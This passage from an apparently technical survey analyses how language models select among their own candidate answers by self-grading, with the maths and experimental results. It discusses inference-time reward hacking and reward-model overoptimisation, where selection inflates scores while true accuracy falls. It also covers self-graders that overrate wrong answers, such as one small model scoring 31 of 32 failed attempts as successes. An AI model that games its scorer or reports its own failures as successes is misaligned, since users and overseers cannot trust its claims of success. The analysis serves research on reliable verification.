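where the covariance is over the answers to one question, weighted by their current probabilities. Average quality rises while better answers tend to score higher, and falls once they tend to score lower. Tomihari and Sato derive this for log-probability, and the same steps work for any fixed score. Best-of-N reweights answers by a different formula, but it depends on covariance in a similar way, as the normal model below makes explicit.

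In their experiments on 500 competition problems, single samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct 50.8% of the time. Keeping the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, out of four, raised accuracy to 68.0%. They then repeated the test in a case where the covariance is zero, using a model with random weights, which writes gibberish. Selection and sharpening still raised the self-score, but accuracy stayed at zero.

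The sharpening account is still only a suggestion for written critiques. Huang and colleagues say their definition covers a model that grades its own answers when prompted, but they did not test such grades, and they list richer self-scores as future work. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers guarantees for the kind of repeated training that Yuan and colleagues introduced, but it too replaces the written grades with log-probability. The simplification matters because a written grade also depends on which critique the model happens to write, while the log-probability of a given answer is fixed.

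### Choosing the answer and the critique together

A candidate can get a high grade because its answer is good or because its critique is generous. Selection depends only on the grade, so it favours both. Suppose only one critique in ten gives a certain wrong answer a passing grade. Whenever that answer is accepted, it comes with one of those generous critiques. The selected critiques are therefore more favourable than the model's typical critiques of the same answers.

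A simple model shows how much of the winner's advantage is real. Write

score = quality + optimism

where *optimism* is the part of a self-score that does not come from the quality of the answer. Assume that quality and optimism are independent and normally distributed, and measure both from their averages. Give quality a variance of 1 and optimism a variance of v, so that the standard deviation of the score is √(1 + v). Let m_N be the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score then exceeds the average by m_N · √(1 + v). Under these assumptions, that excess divides between quality and optimism in proportion to their variances:

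expected gain in quality = m_N / √(1 + v)

expected gain in optimism = m_N · v / √(1 + v)

For N = 100, m_N is about 2.51. The gains, rounded to two decimals, are:

| Variance of optimism | Gain in quality | Gain in optimism | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 5.61 |

Half of the winner's advantage is real when the grader's error has a variance of 1, but only a fifth is real when the variance is 4. The least reliable grader in the table also produces the winner with the highest score, so a high top score is no evidence that selection has worked well. The same fractions apply to threshold acceptance, where candidates in the top 1% by score are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean.

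This can happen even if the grader isn't generous on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. They recommend Bayesian adjustment, which in the normal model means multiplying the winner's lead over the average by 1/(1 + v). This gives a realistic expectation of the winner's quality but doesn't change which candidate wins, because it shrinks every lead by the same factor.

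*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a model of this kind on systems that rewrite their own instructions. At each step, a language model proposed four new versions, and the researchers scored each one on a small set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the best-scoring version kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead over the average proposal when tested on new tasks, depending on the setting. The normal model, with inputs estimated from the same runs, predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. The scoring errors came from small test sets, so the experiment supports the normal model of selection but does not measure how much critiques overrate answers.

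In the limiting case, only the critiques vary. Suppose a model writes ten critiques of one fixed answer and the developer keeps the one with the highest grade. If the grades average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten averages about 7.5, yet the answer is unchanged. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that when judgements of a single item differ only by chance, the highest is the one with the largest error. *Optimizer's curse*, an online reference entry, quotes a smaller example from Smith and Winkler, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85.

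Keeping the highest grade from several critiques does more harm with a threshold than with best-of-N. If every answer gets ten critiques and keeps its highest grade, all the scores rise by similar amounts, and the ranking doesn't necessarily get worse. But with a fixed threshold of 8, the answer in the example would pass about 2% of the time on one critique and about 21% of the time on the best of ten. Regrading rejected answers until they pass causes the same problem.

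Averaging critiques leaves in place whatever optimism they share, and the model shows how much that costs. If the optimism in any two critiques of the same answer has correlation r, the average of k critiques has variance

v · (r + (1 − r)/k)

which is the formula Arbuzov gives for panels of judges. Take v = 4 and r = 0.25. Averaging ten critiques cuts the variance from 4 to 1.3 and raises the expected gain in quality for N = 100 from 1.12 to 1.65. Even unlimited critiques can't raise it above 1.77, because a variance of 1 remains. That remainder comes from features of the answer that every critique overrates, such as a confident tone.

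Grading the winner again with a new critique shows how much of the optimism is chance variation between critiques and how much comes from the answer itself. In the v = 4 example, the winner's grade should drop from 5.61 above the average to about 1.12 if the optimism is all chance, and stay at 5.61 if it all comes from the answer. A grade that stays high therefore rules out a lucky critique, but the model may still consistently overrate that answer.

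### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes independent candidates, normal distributions, and optimism that is unrelated to quality. Normality is the easiest assumption to drop, though dropping it changes the numbers. Hu and Tang found that the normal model was too favourable when a few proposals were far worse than the rest. Quality also isn't normal for questions with a single right answer, since each answer is either right or wrong. Once the winner is almost certainly correct, any further rise in its score is optimism.

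A correlation between quality and optimism matters more. Let σ be the standard deviation of optimism and ρ its correlation with quality, where ρ ranges from −1 to 1. If the two are jointly normal, then

expected gain in quality = m_N · (1 + ρσ) / √(1 + σ² + 2ρσ)

The fraction is the correlation between quality and score. Perfect selection would gain m_N, and a real grader gains m_N multiplied by that correlation. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so selection should have captured about 27% of the possible improvement; it captured 21%. Ties and non-normal scores may account for the difference. If optimism is independent of quality, a correlation of 0.27 corresponds to an optimism variance of about 13, far above the 4 in the worked example, although GPT-5 was grading other models' responses.

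With σ = 2 and N = 100, the gain is 1.12 if quality and optimism are independent, as in the table. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1.90, because the better answers also get the more generous critiques. At −0.5 the gain is exactly zero, and the winner's higher score comes entirely from optimism. At −0.8 the gain is −1.12, so the winner is worse than an average draw even though its score is 3.36 higher. Such a correlation could arise if, for example, critiques of vague answers contained fewer objections. The gain turns negative only when ρσ is below −1, so if optimism varies less than quality does (σ < 1), no correlation can make the winner worse than average in this model.

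## How grading errors limit the result, however many answers are drawn

The quality-plus-optimism model treats quality as continuous, but many answers are either right or wrong. For these, two rates describe a grader that accepts or rejects each candidate. The *true-accept rate* (TAR) is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the *false-accept rate* (FAR) is the share of incorrect candidates it accepts.

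If a share p of the candidates is correct, then p · TAR of all candidates are correct and pass, while (1 − p) · FAR are incorrect and pass. Therefore

share of accepted answers that are correct = p · TAR / (p · TAR + (1 − p) · FAR)

Suppose a model gets a hard question right 5% of the time, and a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are correct, and 45 of those pass. Of the 950 incorrect answers, 285 pass. Only 45 of the 330 accepted answers, or 13.6%, are correct.

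The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted answer is correct = p / (1 − p) × TAR / FAR

When this grader accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct triple, whatever the question. If the model gets a question right half the time, 75% of the accepted answers are correct. If p is 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, so only about 14% of the accepted answers are correct. Raising that to 90% would take a TAR/FAR ratio of 171, which means a FAR of about 0.5% at the same TAR.

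### Grading every answer several times

A developer could grade each candidate three times and keep only those that pass every time. If the errors are independent, a correct answer passes all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and an incorrect one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The share of accepted answers that are correct then rises from 13.6% to 58.7%.

Now suppose that 10% of incorrect answers always pass, because they contain a mistake the grader never notices. The other 90% must pass 22.2% of the time for the overall FAR to stay at 30%. A single grade gives the same result as before, but the chance that an incorrect answer passes three times is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³, or about 0.11, so only 25.9% of accepted answers are correct.

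| Passes required | Correct share, independent errors | Correct share, 10% of incorrect answers always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 58.7% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 23.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 15.5% |

In the last column, further grading eventually lowers the correct share. After three passes, nearly all the remaining incorrect answers are ones that always pass, while each extra grade still rejects a tenth of the remaining correct answers. Accepting an answer when most of its grades are passes avoids this loss, but even with unlimited grades the correct share reaches only 34.5%.

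Grading an answer repeatedly, like averaging critiques, removes only the random error. It gives a more precise estimate of how likely the grader is to accept an answer, even a wrong one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a coding task that asked for the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers. The task's tests contained only whole numbers, so the solution passed and would pass on every rerun.

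Different models can also make the same grading errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed how eight language models graded the answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 incorrect answers were accepted by at least six of the eight graders. If the graders had erred independently at their average rate, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many. When a single model grades an answer repeatedly, its errors probably overlap at least as much.

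Iyengar also proves that, with enough candidates, a majority vote among graders lowers the correct share exactly when it multiplies the FAR by a larger factor than the TAR. On MATH-500, replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such calls raised the FAR from 50.7% to 53.4% and the TAR from 93.1% to 95.5%. The FAR grew by the larger factor, though the final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the nine calls cut the FAR by a quarter and raised the TAR by 7%, and accuracy improved by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and 4.8 with 64. Whether extra grading is worth the added computation therefore has to be measured for each kind of question.

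### Drawing more answers

The accepted-answer formula doesn't contain N. More draws make it more likely that some candidate passes, but they don't make a passing candidate more likely to be correct. For a selector that picks at random among the accepted candidates, Iyengar derives

selected accuracy = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a = p · TAR is the chance that a draw is correct and passes, and s = a + (1 − p) · FAR is the chance that it passes at all. The first factor is the correct share from before. The second is the chance that at least one of N candidates passes. For the hard question with a single grade per candidate, the formula gives:

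| N | Chance that a candidate passes | Selected accuracy | Pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 8 | 96% | 13.1% | 34% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 13.6% | 99% |

With 100 draws, the model almost certainly produces a correct answer, but the selector returns one less than a seventh of the time.

Across a set of questions, the accuracy of the returned answers can fall as N grows. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model's answers are correct 90% of the time on the easy ones and 1% of the time on the hard ones. Its grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. For any N, accepted answers are then correct 99% of the time on easy questions and 15% of the time on hard ones. With one draw per question, nearly all the accepted answers come from easy questions, and 94% are correct. With 50 draws, almost every hard question also gets an accepted answer,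 and only 58% of accepted answers are correct. The share of all questions answered correctly rises from 41% to 57%, but the share answered wrongly rises much more. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0, two draws give the highest expected score.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect with HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They accepted any program that passed the original tests and used a larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to check which were correct. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, because the problems still unsolved after a few attempts were mostly hard. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was not counted. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. Several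 weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily lower the FAR. In Iyengar's reanalysis of these programs, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect ones from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. A FAR measured on one model's answers therefore can't be applied to another's. Accepted programs from strong models are still more often correct, because strong models have a much higher p.

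Mathematics has a similar problem when software checks only the final answer, because a solution with faulty reasoning can still pass. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that, for each number of answers drawn, accuracy was lower under manual marking than under automatic marking. It also reports that these false positives were more common on harder tests.

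### What the ROC curve determines

A score from 0 to 10 can be turned into a pass/fail grade by setting a threshold, and each threshold has its own TAR and FAR. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots TAR against FAR at every threshold. It starts at zero on both axes, where the threshold is so high that nothing passes, and ends at 100% on both, where everything passes. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the curve is a diagonal line and the area is 0.5.

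Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gives its answers only three different grades:

| Grade | Share of correct answers | Share of incorrect answers | Answers with this grade that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 8 | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% | 7% |

The area under this curve is 0.72, so the grades carry real information. A threshold of 8 accepts 80% of correct and 30% of incorrect answers, which doubles accuracy to 40% and takes 2.5 draws per accepted answer on average. But answers with a grade of 10 are mostly wrong, perhaps because the grader is impressed by a particular kind of confident mistake. Best-of-N finds more of them as N grows:

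| N | Selected accuracy | Pass@N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 27.0% | 36% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 59% |
| 8 | 27.9% | 83% |
| 32 | 12.9% | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 11.1% | 100% |

With four draws, the selected answer usually has a grade of 8. With 32, at least one answer almost always has a 10, and accuracy is lower than without selection.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that, for a given question, p and the ROC curve completely determine the accuracy of both best-of-N and rejection sampling. Here rejection sampling means drawing until one candidate reaches the threshold, so its accuracy is the accepted-answer formula at that point on the curve. Let T(F) be the TAR at the threshold where the FAR is F. Then for N of at least 2,

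accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The term subtracted from 1 is the probability that an incorrect candidate wins. Any of the N candidates could win, and each is incorrect with probability 1 − p. If a share F of incorrect answers outscores a given incorrect candidate, ψ(F) is the probability that another random candidate scores lower than it. The incorrect candidate wins if all N − 1 others score lower, and the integral averages the probability of this over the possible values of F.

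With unlimited draws, only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is highest. Let m be the slope there, which is the ratio of TAR to FAR among the very highest scores. Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-N and rejection sampling both approach

p · m / (p · m + 1 − p)

This is the accepted-answer formula with m in place of TAR/FAR. In the example, the slope m is 0.5, so the limit is 11.1%. A slope of 1 would give 20%, the accuracy of a single draw, and a slope of 10 would give 71%. The limit is 100% only if some correct answers score higher than every incorrect one.

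Accuracy can fall as N grows only if the curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere. In the example, the slope increases from 0.5 to 3.75. If the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws.

The start of the curve has little effect on accuracy when N is small, so results at small N can't show how accurate the selected answers will be at large N. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to any given N are compatible with accuracy later falling to zero or rising to 100%. In their experiments, models scored answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged five scores. On one grade-school problem, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for every grader up to N = 3 and then diverged. On another, where Llama-3.2-3B graded its own answers, the measured curve was partly non-concave.

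How reliably the highest score identifies a correct answer can also vary by subject. Iyengar tested choosing the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many graders. On MATH-500, this method was 86% to 93% accurate, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that a language-model judge accepted. On GPQA, it was about 43% accurate, below the 46% to 49% achieved with a single judge call.

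### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* means selecting so hard by an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Cobbe and colleagues saw this in 2021, when accuracy dropped beyond about 400 solutions per problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, and used these to choose among N answers. True quality followed

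gain in quality = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, for which they used log N − (N − 1)/N. The constants α and β depend on the scorer. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The researchers chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. Over that range d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, so a 60-fold increase in N is a modest increase in selection pressure. Larger scorers and more training data both improved the results.

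Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality shrink the gain but never reverse it, so they can't explain the decline, as Gao and colleagues point out. Either the errors depend on quality or they aren't normally distributed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much the shape of the error distribution matters. They model the score as true quality plus an independent error and ask what happens to the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold as the threshold rises. A *heavy-tailed* error takes extreme values far more often than a normally distributed one. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, average quality above the threshold eventually returns to the average of unselected answers, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error and is almost no evidence of quality. If extreme errors are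 rare enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

This result may not describe current graders. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, and they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which heavier error tails make quality fall as selection gets stricter. But *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy tails, the score of a best-of-N winner grows no faster than a power of log N. This bound doesn't guarantee that quality rises with the score.

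Grades from 0 to 10 can't be arbitrarily extreme, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The corresponding failure occurs when the ROC curve has a starting slope of 1. Correct and incorrect answers are then equally likely to get the very highest scores, so with unlimited draws, selection does no better than a single draw.

### Limiting the number of draws

The simplest response is to stop drawing answers before quality falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses examples of known true quality to find the best number of answers to draw, N. They support it with a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, true quality under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows.

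That claim is too general. Suppose that in the three-grade example one candidate in 10,000 gets an 11, and that all of these are correct. Accuracy then peaks at N = 4, falls to about 12% and later climbs towards 100%. But it takes more than 2,000 draws to return to its earlier peak, so stopping at N = 4 would often still be sensible.

Iyengar also uses a small set of questions with known answers, but uses it to choose the number of draws, the number of grades and the threshold together. On new questions, a version of this method always came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. The best threshold depended on the number of attempts. When a software agent made one attempt at each problem, rejecting attempts that a grader scored below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it threw out correct solutions with nothing to replace them. A lenient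 threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

How large N can usefully be also depends on how much data trained the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the scorer's training data and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further selection brings no more benefit. They repeated the 2022 experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality, training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The best gain over all N closely followed a straight line in √(log M), although for the smallest scorer log M fitted almost equally well. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) grows by only 40%. The result applies to scorers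 trained on comparisons, and a model that grades itself from a prompt has no obvious M.

### Penalising atypical answers

Limiting N gives up whatever additional draws could have found. *Pessimism* keeps drawing but trusts a score less where it is more likely to be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first show that no selection method can avoid every loss. Let ε² be the scorer's average squared error on ordinary answers from the model, and let C measure how rarely the model writes the good answers that selection is looking for. For any method, there are cases where the result falls short of those good answers by at least

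¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, however many answers the model draws. The paper's own method accepts candidates at random, favouring high scores but limiting how far the selection can move from the model's usual answers. Its performance provably doesn't degrade as N grows. In the paper's test on grade-school problems, best-of-N improved and then declined, while this method did not decline.

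In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this is too conservative, because it holds back all unusual answers equally. They instead penalise each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on text unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score and keep the answer with the highest result.

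They tested this on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 candidates per question. The small network trained only on answers to GSM8K, the grade-school problems. BIG-Bench Hard is a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
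| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model still gave the best results.

One wrong answer shows how the penalty can correct the reward model's ranking. A problem said that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does 400 pounds. In a long, orderly solution, the model instead took half of 100 pounds, the amount for a third person, David. The reward model ranked this solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues suggest that the penalty was probably so large because the solution didn't give the final number in the format the prompt asked for. Part of the gain may therefore come from formatting.

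Pessimism works best when high-scoring mistakes are unusual. In the multiplication example from the first section, a strong enough penalty on rare answers would remove 418, which appeared once, but would then favour 398, the wrong answer that appeared four times. The same penalty could also discard a correct answer that the model rarely finds, such as the one correct solution among 200 that Zhao and colleagues recovered by self-grading.

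## How often models pick out their own correct answers

Picking one of a model's candidates at random gives, on average, its single-sample accuracy. Picking perfectly gives pass@N. The distance between the two is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a selector recovers is

recovered share = (selected accuracy − single-sample accuracy) / (pass@N − single-sample accuracy)

The share recovered is 0% for a selector that performs at chance and negative for one that does worse. For the Codex-S result in the first section, the share is (44.5 − 37.7) / (77.5 − 37.7), or 17%. In the multiplication example, two of the eight candidates were correct, but best-of-8 returned a wrong one. If that example is treated as a one-question test, the share is (0 − 25) / (100 − 25), or −33%.

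The recovered share of the headroom depends on N, because pass@N keeps rising as the model draws more answers, so a result for 8 candidates can't be compared directly with one for 200. Some studies measure headroom from the accuracy of majority voting instead of a single sample, which usually makes the recovered share smaller.

The *generation-verification gap* measures the effect of filtering answers rather than picking one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average quality of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by the model's own grades, minus the average quality before. In the multiplication example, a threshold of 8 raises the correct share from 25% to 33.3%, so the gap is 8.3 percentage points. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides each question's gap by the most that filtering could have added. In the example, the relative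 gap is 8.3 / 75, or 11%.

Neither version measures grading skill alone. The accepted-answer formula from the previous section shows this for a grader that always accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones:

| Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 points | 9% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 points | 50% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 points | 66% |

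The grader is equally good in every row. The absolute gap is largest in the middle rows, and the relative gap rises with the accuracy of the answers. Claims that self-selection gets better or worse as models improve can therefore depend on which measure the researcher uses.

### Results from older models

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of open base models, which haven't been further trained to follow instructions. Each model graded every answer once. On the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, nearly all the grading methods gave the smallest models no improvement. When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

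The higher accuracy of larger models, shown in the table above, could explain part of that growth, but not all of it. Song and colleagues also had Qwen-2 models of different sizes score the same GSM8K answers, all written by the smallest model. The gap was 0.6 points with the smallest model as grader and 21.6 points with the largest, so larger models were better graders. Larger models' answers were also harder to grade. The largest model gained only 2.3 points by filtering its own answers, and filtering them with the smallest model's scores lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

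An earlier study, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that models did almost no better when they chose among their own answers than when one was picked at random from the same set. Each model wrote several answers to a question, then chose the best of them in a single prompt. The tests covered grade-school mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and following instructions, and the models included GPT-4-turbo and several versions of Llama.

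In 54 of 56 experiments, models choosing among their own answers did not do significantly better than picking at random. Llama-3 70B's accuracy rose only from 77.7% to 78.8% on GSM8K, and Llama-2 7B's fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia. The two significant gains, both on trivia, were small.

This count is weaker evidence against self-selection than it seems. Jiang and colleagues tested whether they could reject the hypothesis that choosing is no better than generating, and such a test can easily miss a modest real gain. They also kept the sampling temperature fairly low so that every candidate was probable. If the candidates mostly agree, choosing among them can improve accuracy only a little, however good the model's judgement is. The result does show that asking a model of that period for its best answer was not a dependable way to improve accuracy, even with examples of step-by-step reasoning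 in the prompt.

### Two hundred candidates with fifty checks each

The most favourable results come from Zhao and colleagues, whose method let Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, find the one correct solution among 200 in the first section. Their procedure had three stages:

1. The model wrote 200 solutions to each question at a high temperature, 1.5.
2. It checked each solution up to 50 times in separate conversations. In each check it first rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then searched it for errors and judged whether the final answer was correct. The score was the average of these verdicts.
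3. If the top three solutions scored within 5% of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs. It located the points where two solutions diverged and decided which was right at each point. It repeated every comparison 100 times, and the solution that won the most pairings became the final choice.

To save computation on every test except AIME, the researchers first ran ten checks per solution and dropped any solution whose average score was below 0.2. They also kept at most 15 solutions with the same final answer.

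The table shows the number of questions answered correctly. The last two columns show the recovered headroom calculated from these numbers. LiveBench is a collection of newer test questions, and its reasoning part consists of logic and spatial puzzles.

| Test | Questions | Single sample | Majority vote | Self-selection | At least one of 200 correct | Headroom recovered by voting | Headroom recovered by self-selection |
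|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 30% | 70% |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 49% | 59% |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 23% | 52% |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 16% | 46% |

Self-selection did better than voting on all four tests. The AIME figure is the most striking, but it comes from only 15 questions, so it is also the least certain. All the scores come from single runs because repeating them would have cost too much.

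Much of self-selection's advantage depended on the pairwise comparisons. Without them, it answered 457 MATH questions correctly, three fewer than voting, because the top three candidates' scores averaged nearly 90% and hardly separated them. Leaving out the comparisons also cut the number of correct answers from 135 to 125 on LiveBench Math and from 97 to 94 on the reasoning puzzles.

Rewriting the solutions had a smaller effect. On 120 solutions to six older AIME problems, skipping the rewrite raised the false-accept rate from 7% to 12% and the share of correct solutions rejected from 7% to 11%. On a larger set from MATH, skipping it raised both rates by only one or two points. Splitting each MATH solution into pieces and checking each piece in a separate conversation raised the false-accept rate more, from 17% to 23%.

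More candidates also made selection more accurate on questions where at least one candidate was correct, the opposite of the decline described in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a rigorous correct solution, which is easier to verify than a sloppy one. In ROC terms, correct answers must have been well represented among the highest scores.

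The same method helped a weaker model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, less. It beat voting by five questions out of 500 on MATH and tied with voting on the LiveBench reasoning puzzles. The researchers also took difficult pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from their experiments and asked other models, with only brief instructions, to choose the correct one. GPT-4o chose correctly 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, did so 85% of the time.

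Checking took far more computation than answering. With 200 solutions and 50 checks each, one AIME question required about 130 million output tokens, which cost about $650 at the time. The researchers estimated that the preliminary checks would cut this to about $200, and that using the cheaper Flash model for checking would cut it to $12.

### Whether selection falls behind as models improve

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested newer models on 86 AIME problems, with eight samples per problem, and found a larger shortfall. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but selected a correct one on only 41.9%. Selection therefore achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a single sample, which implies a single-sample accuracy of about 35%. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of the possible improvement. Majority voting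 did not eliminate the shortfall.

On 11 problems, GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among its candidates but chose a wrong one. AIME answers are whole numbers, so there is little doubt about which answers were correct. The recovered shares are lower than in Zhao and colleagues' results, but the number of candidates differs, and the amount of checking may differ too.

Jain also concludes that the shortfall between pass@8 and selected accuracy widens as models get better at generating answers, because it was larger for the stronger of the two models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the absolute shortfall is a poor measure of how well a model selects. Suppose that one model has a single-sample accuracy of 20%, a pass@8 of 40% and a selected accuracy of 28%, while a stronger model has 30%, 70% and 50%. The stronger model has a larger shortfall, at 20 points instead of 12, but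 its selection achieves 50% of the possible gain over single-sample accuracy, compared with 40% for the weaker model.

The shortfall also cannot keep widening as models improve on a fixed test. It is zero for a model that solves nothing, because there are no correct answers to miss, and for one that solves every problem on every attempt, because there are no wrong answers to choose. It therefore has to rise and then fall between those extremes.

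Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, provide data on the later part of this range. They had models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, such as repairing software, with 32 attempts per task. Each model then read the log of every attempt, wrote a short analysis and gave a score from 0 to 1. The models were two small ones with 9 billion parameters and GLM-5.2, a leading open model with 744 billion. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the results for models choosing among their own attempts were:

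| Model | Single attempt | Pass@32 | Headroom recovered | Shortfall from pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 28% | 31 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 23% | 22 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 74% | 5 points |

Here the strongest model had by far the smallest shortfall. On the harder set it recovered 52% of its headroom, compared with 41% and 44% for the small models. A weak grader can contribute very little. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, although only one had succeeded.

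However, these logs include error messages and test output as well as the model's reasoning, so a grader that reads them carefully has evidence that a written solution to a mathematics problem doesn't provide. The comparison is evidence against a general law that selection falls behind as models improve, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would select as well on AIME.

Other evidence suggests that some strong models gain little from checking themselves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open models on nine tests, measuring the gain from checking as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, which had extensive training in reasoning, gained almost nothing from checking themselves,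 while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more.

Some of this difference arises because accurate models have less room to improve when the gap is measured in absolute terms. But training in reasoning, which made Qwen models better at solving problems, also raised their false-accept rate, the rate at which they accept their own wrong answers.

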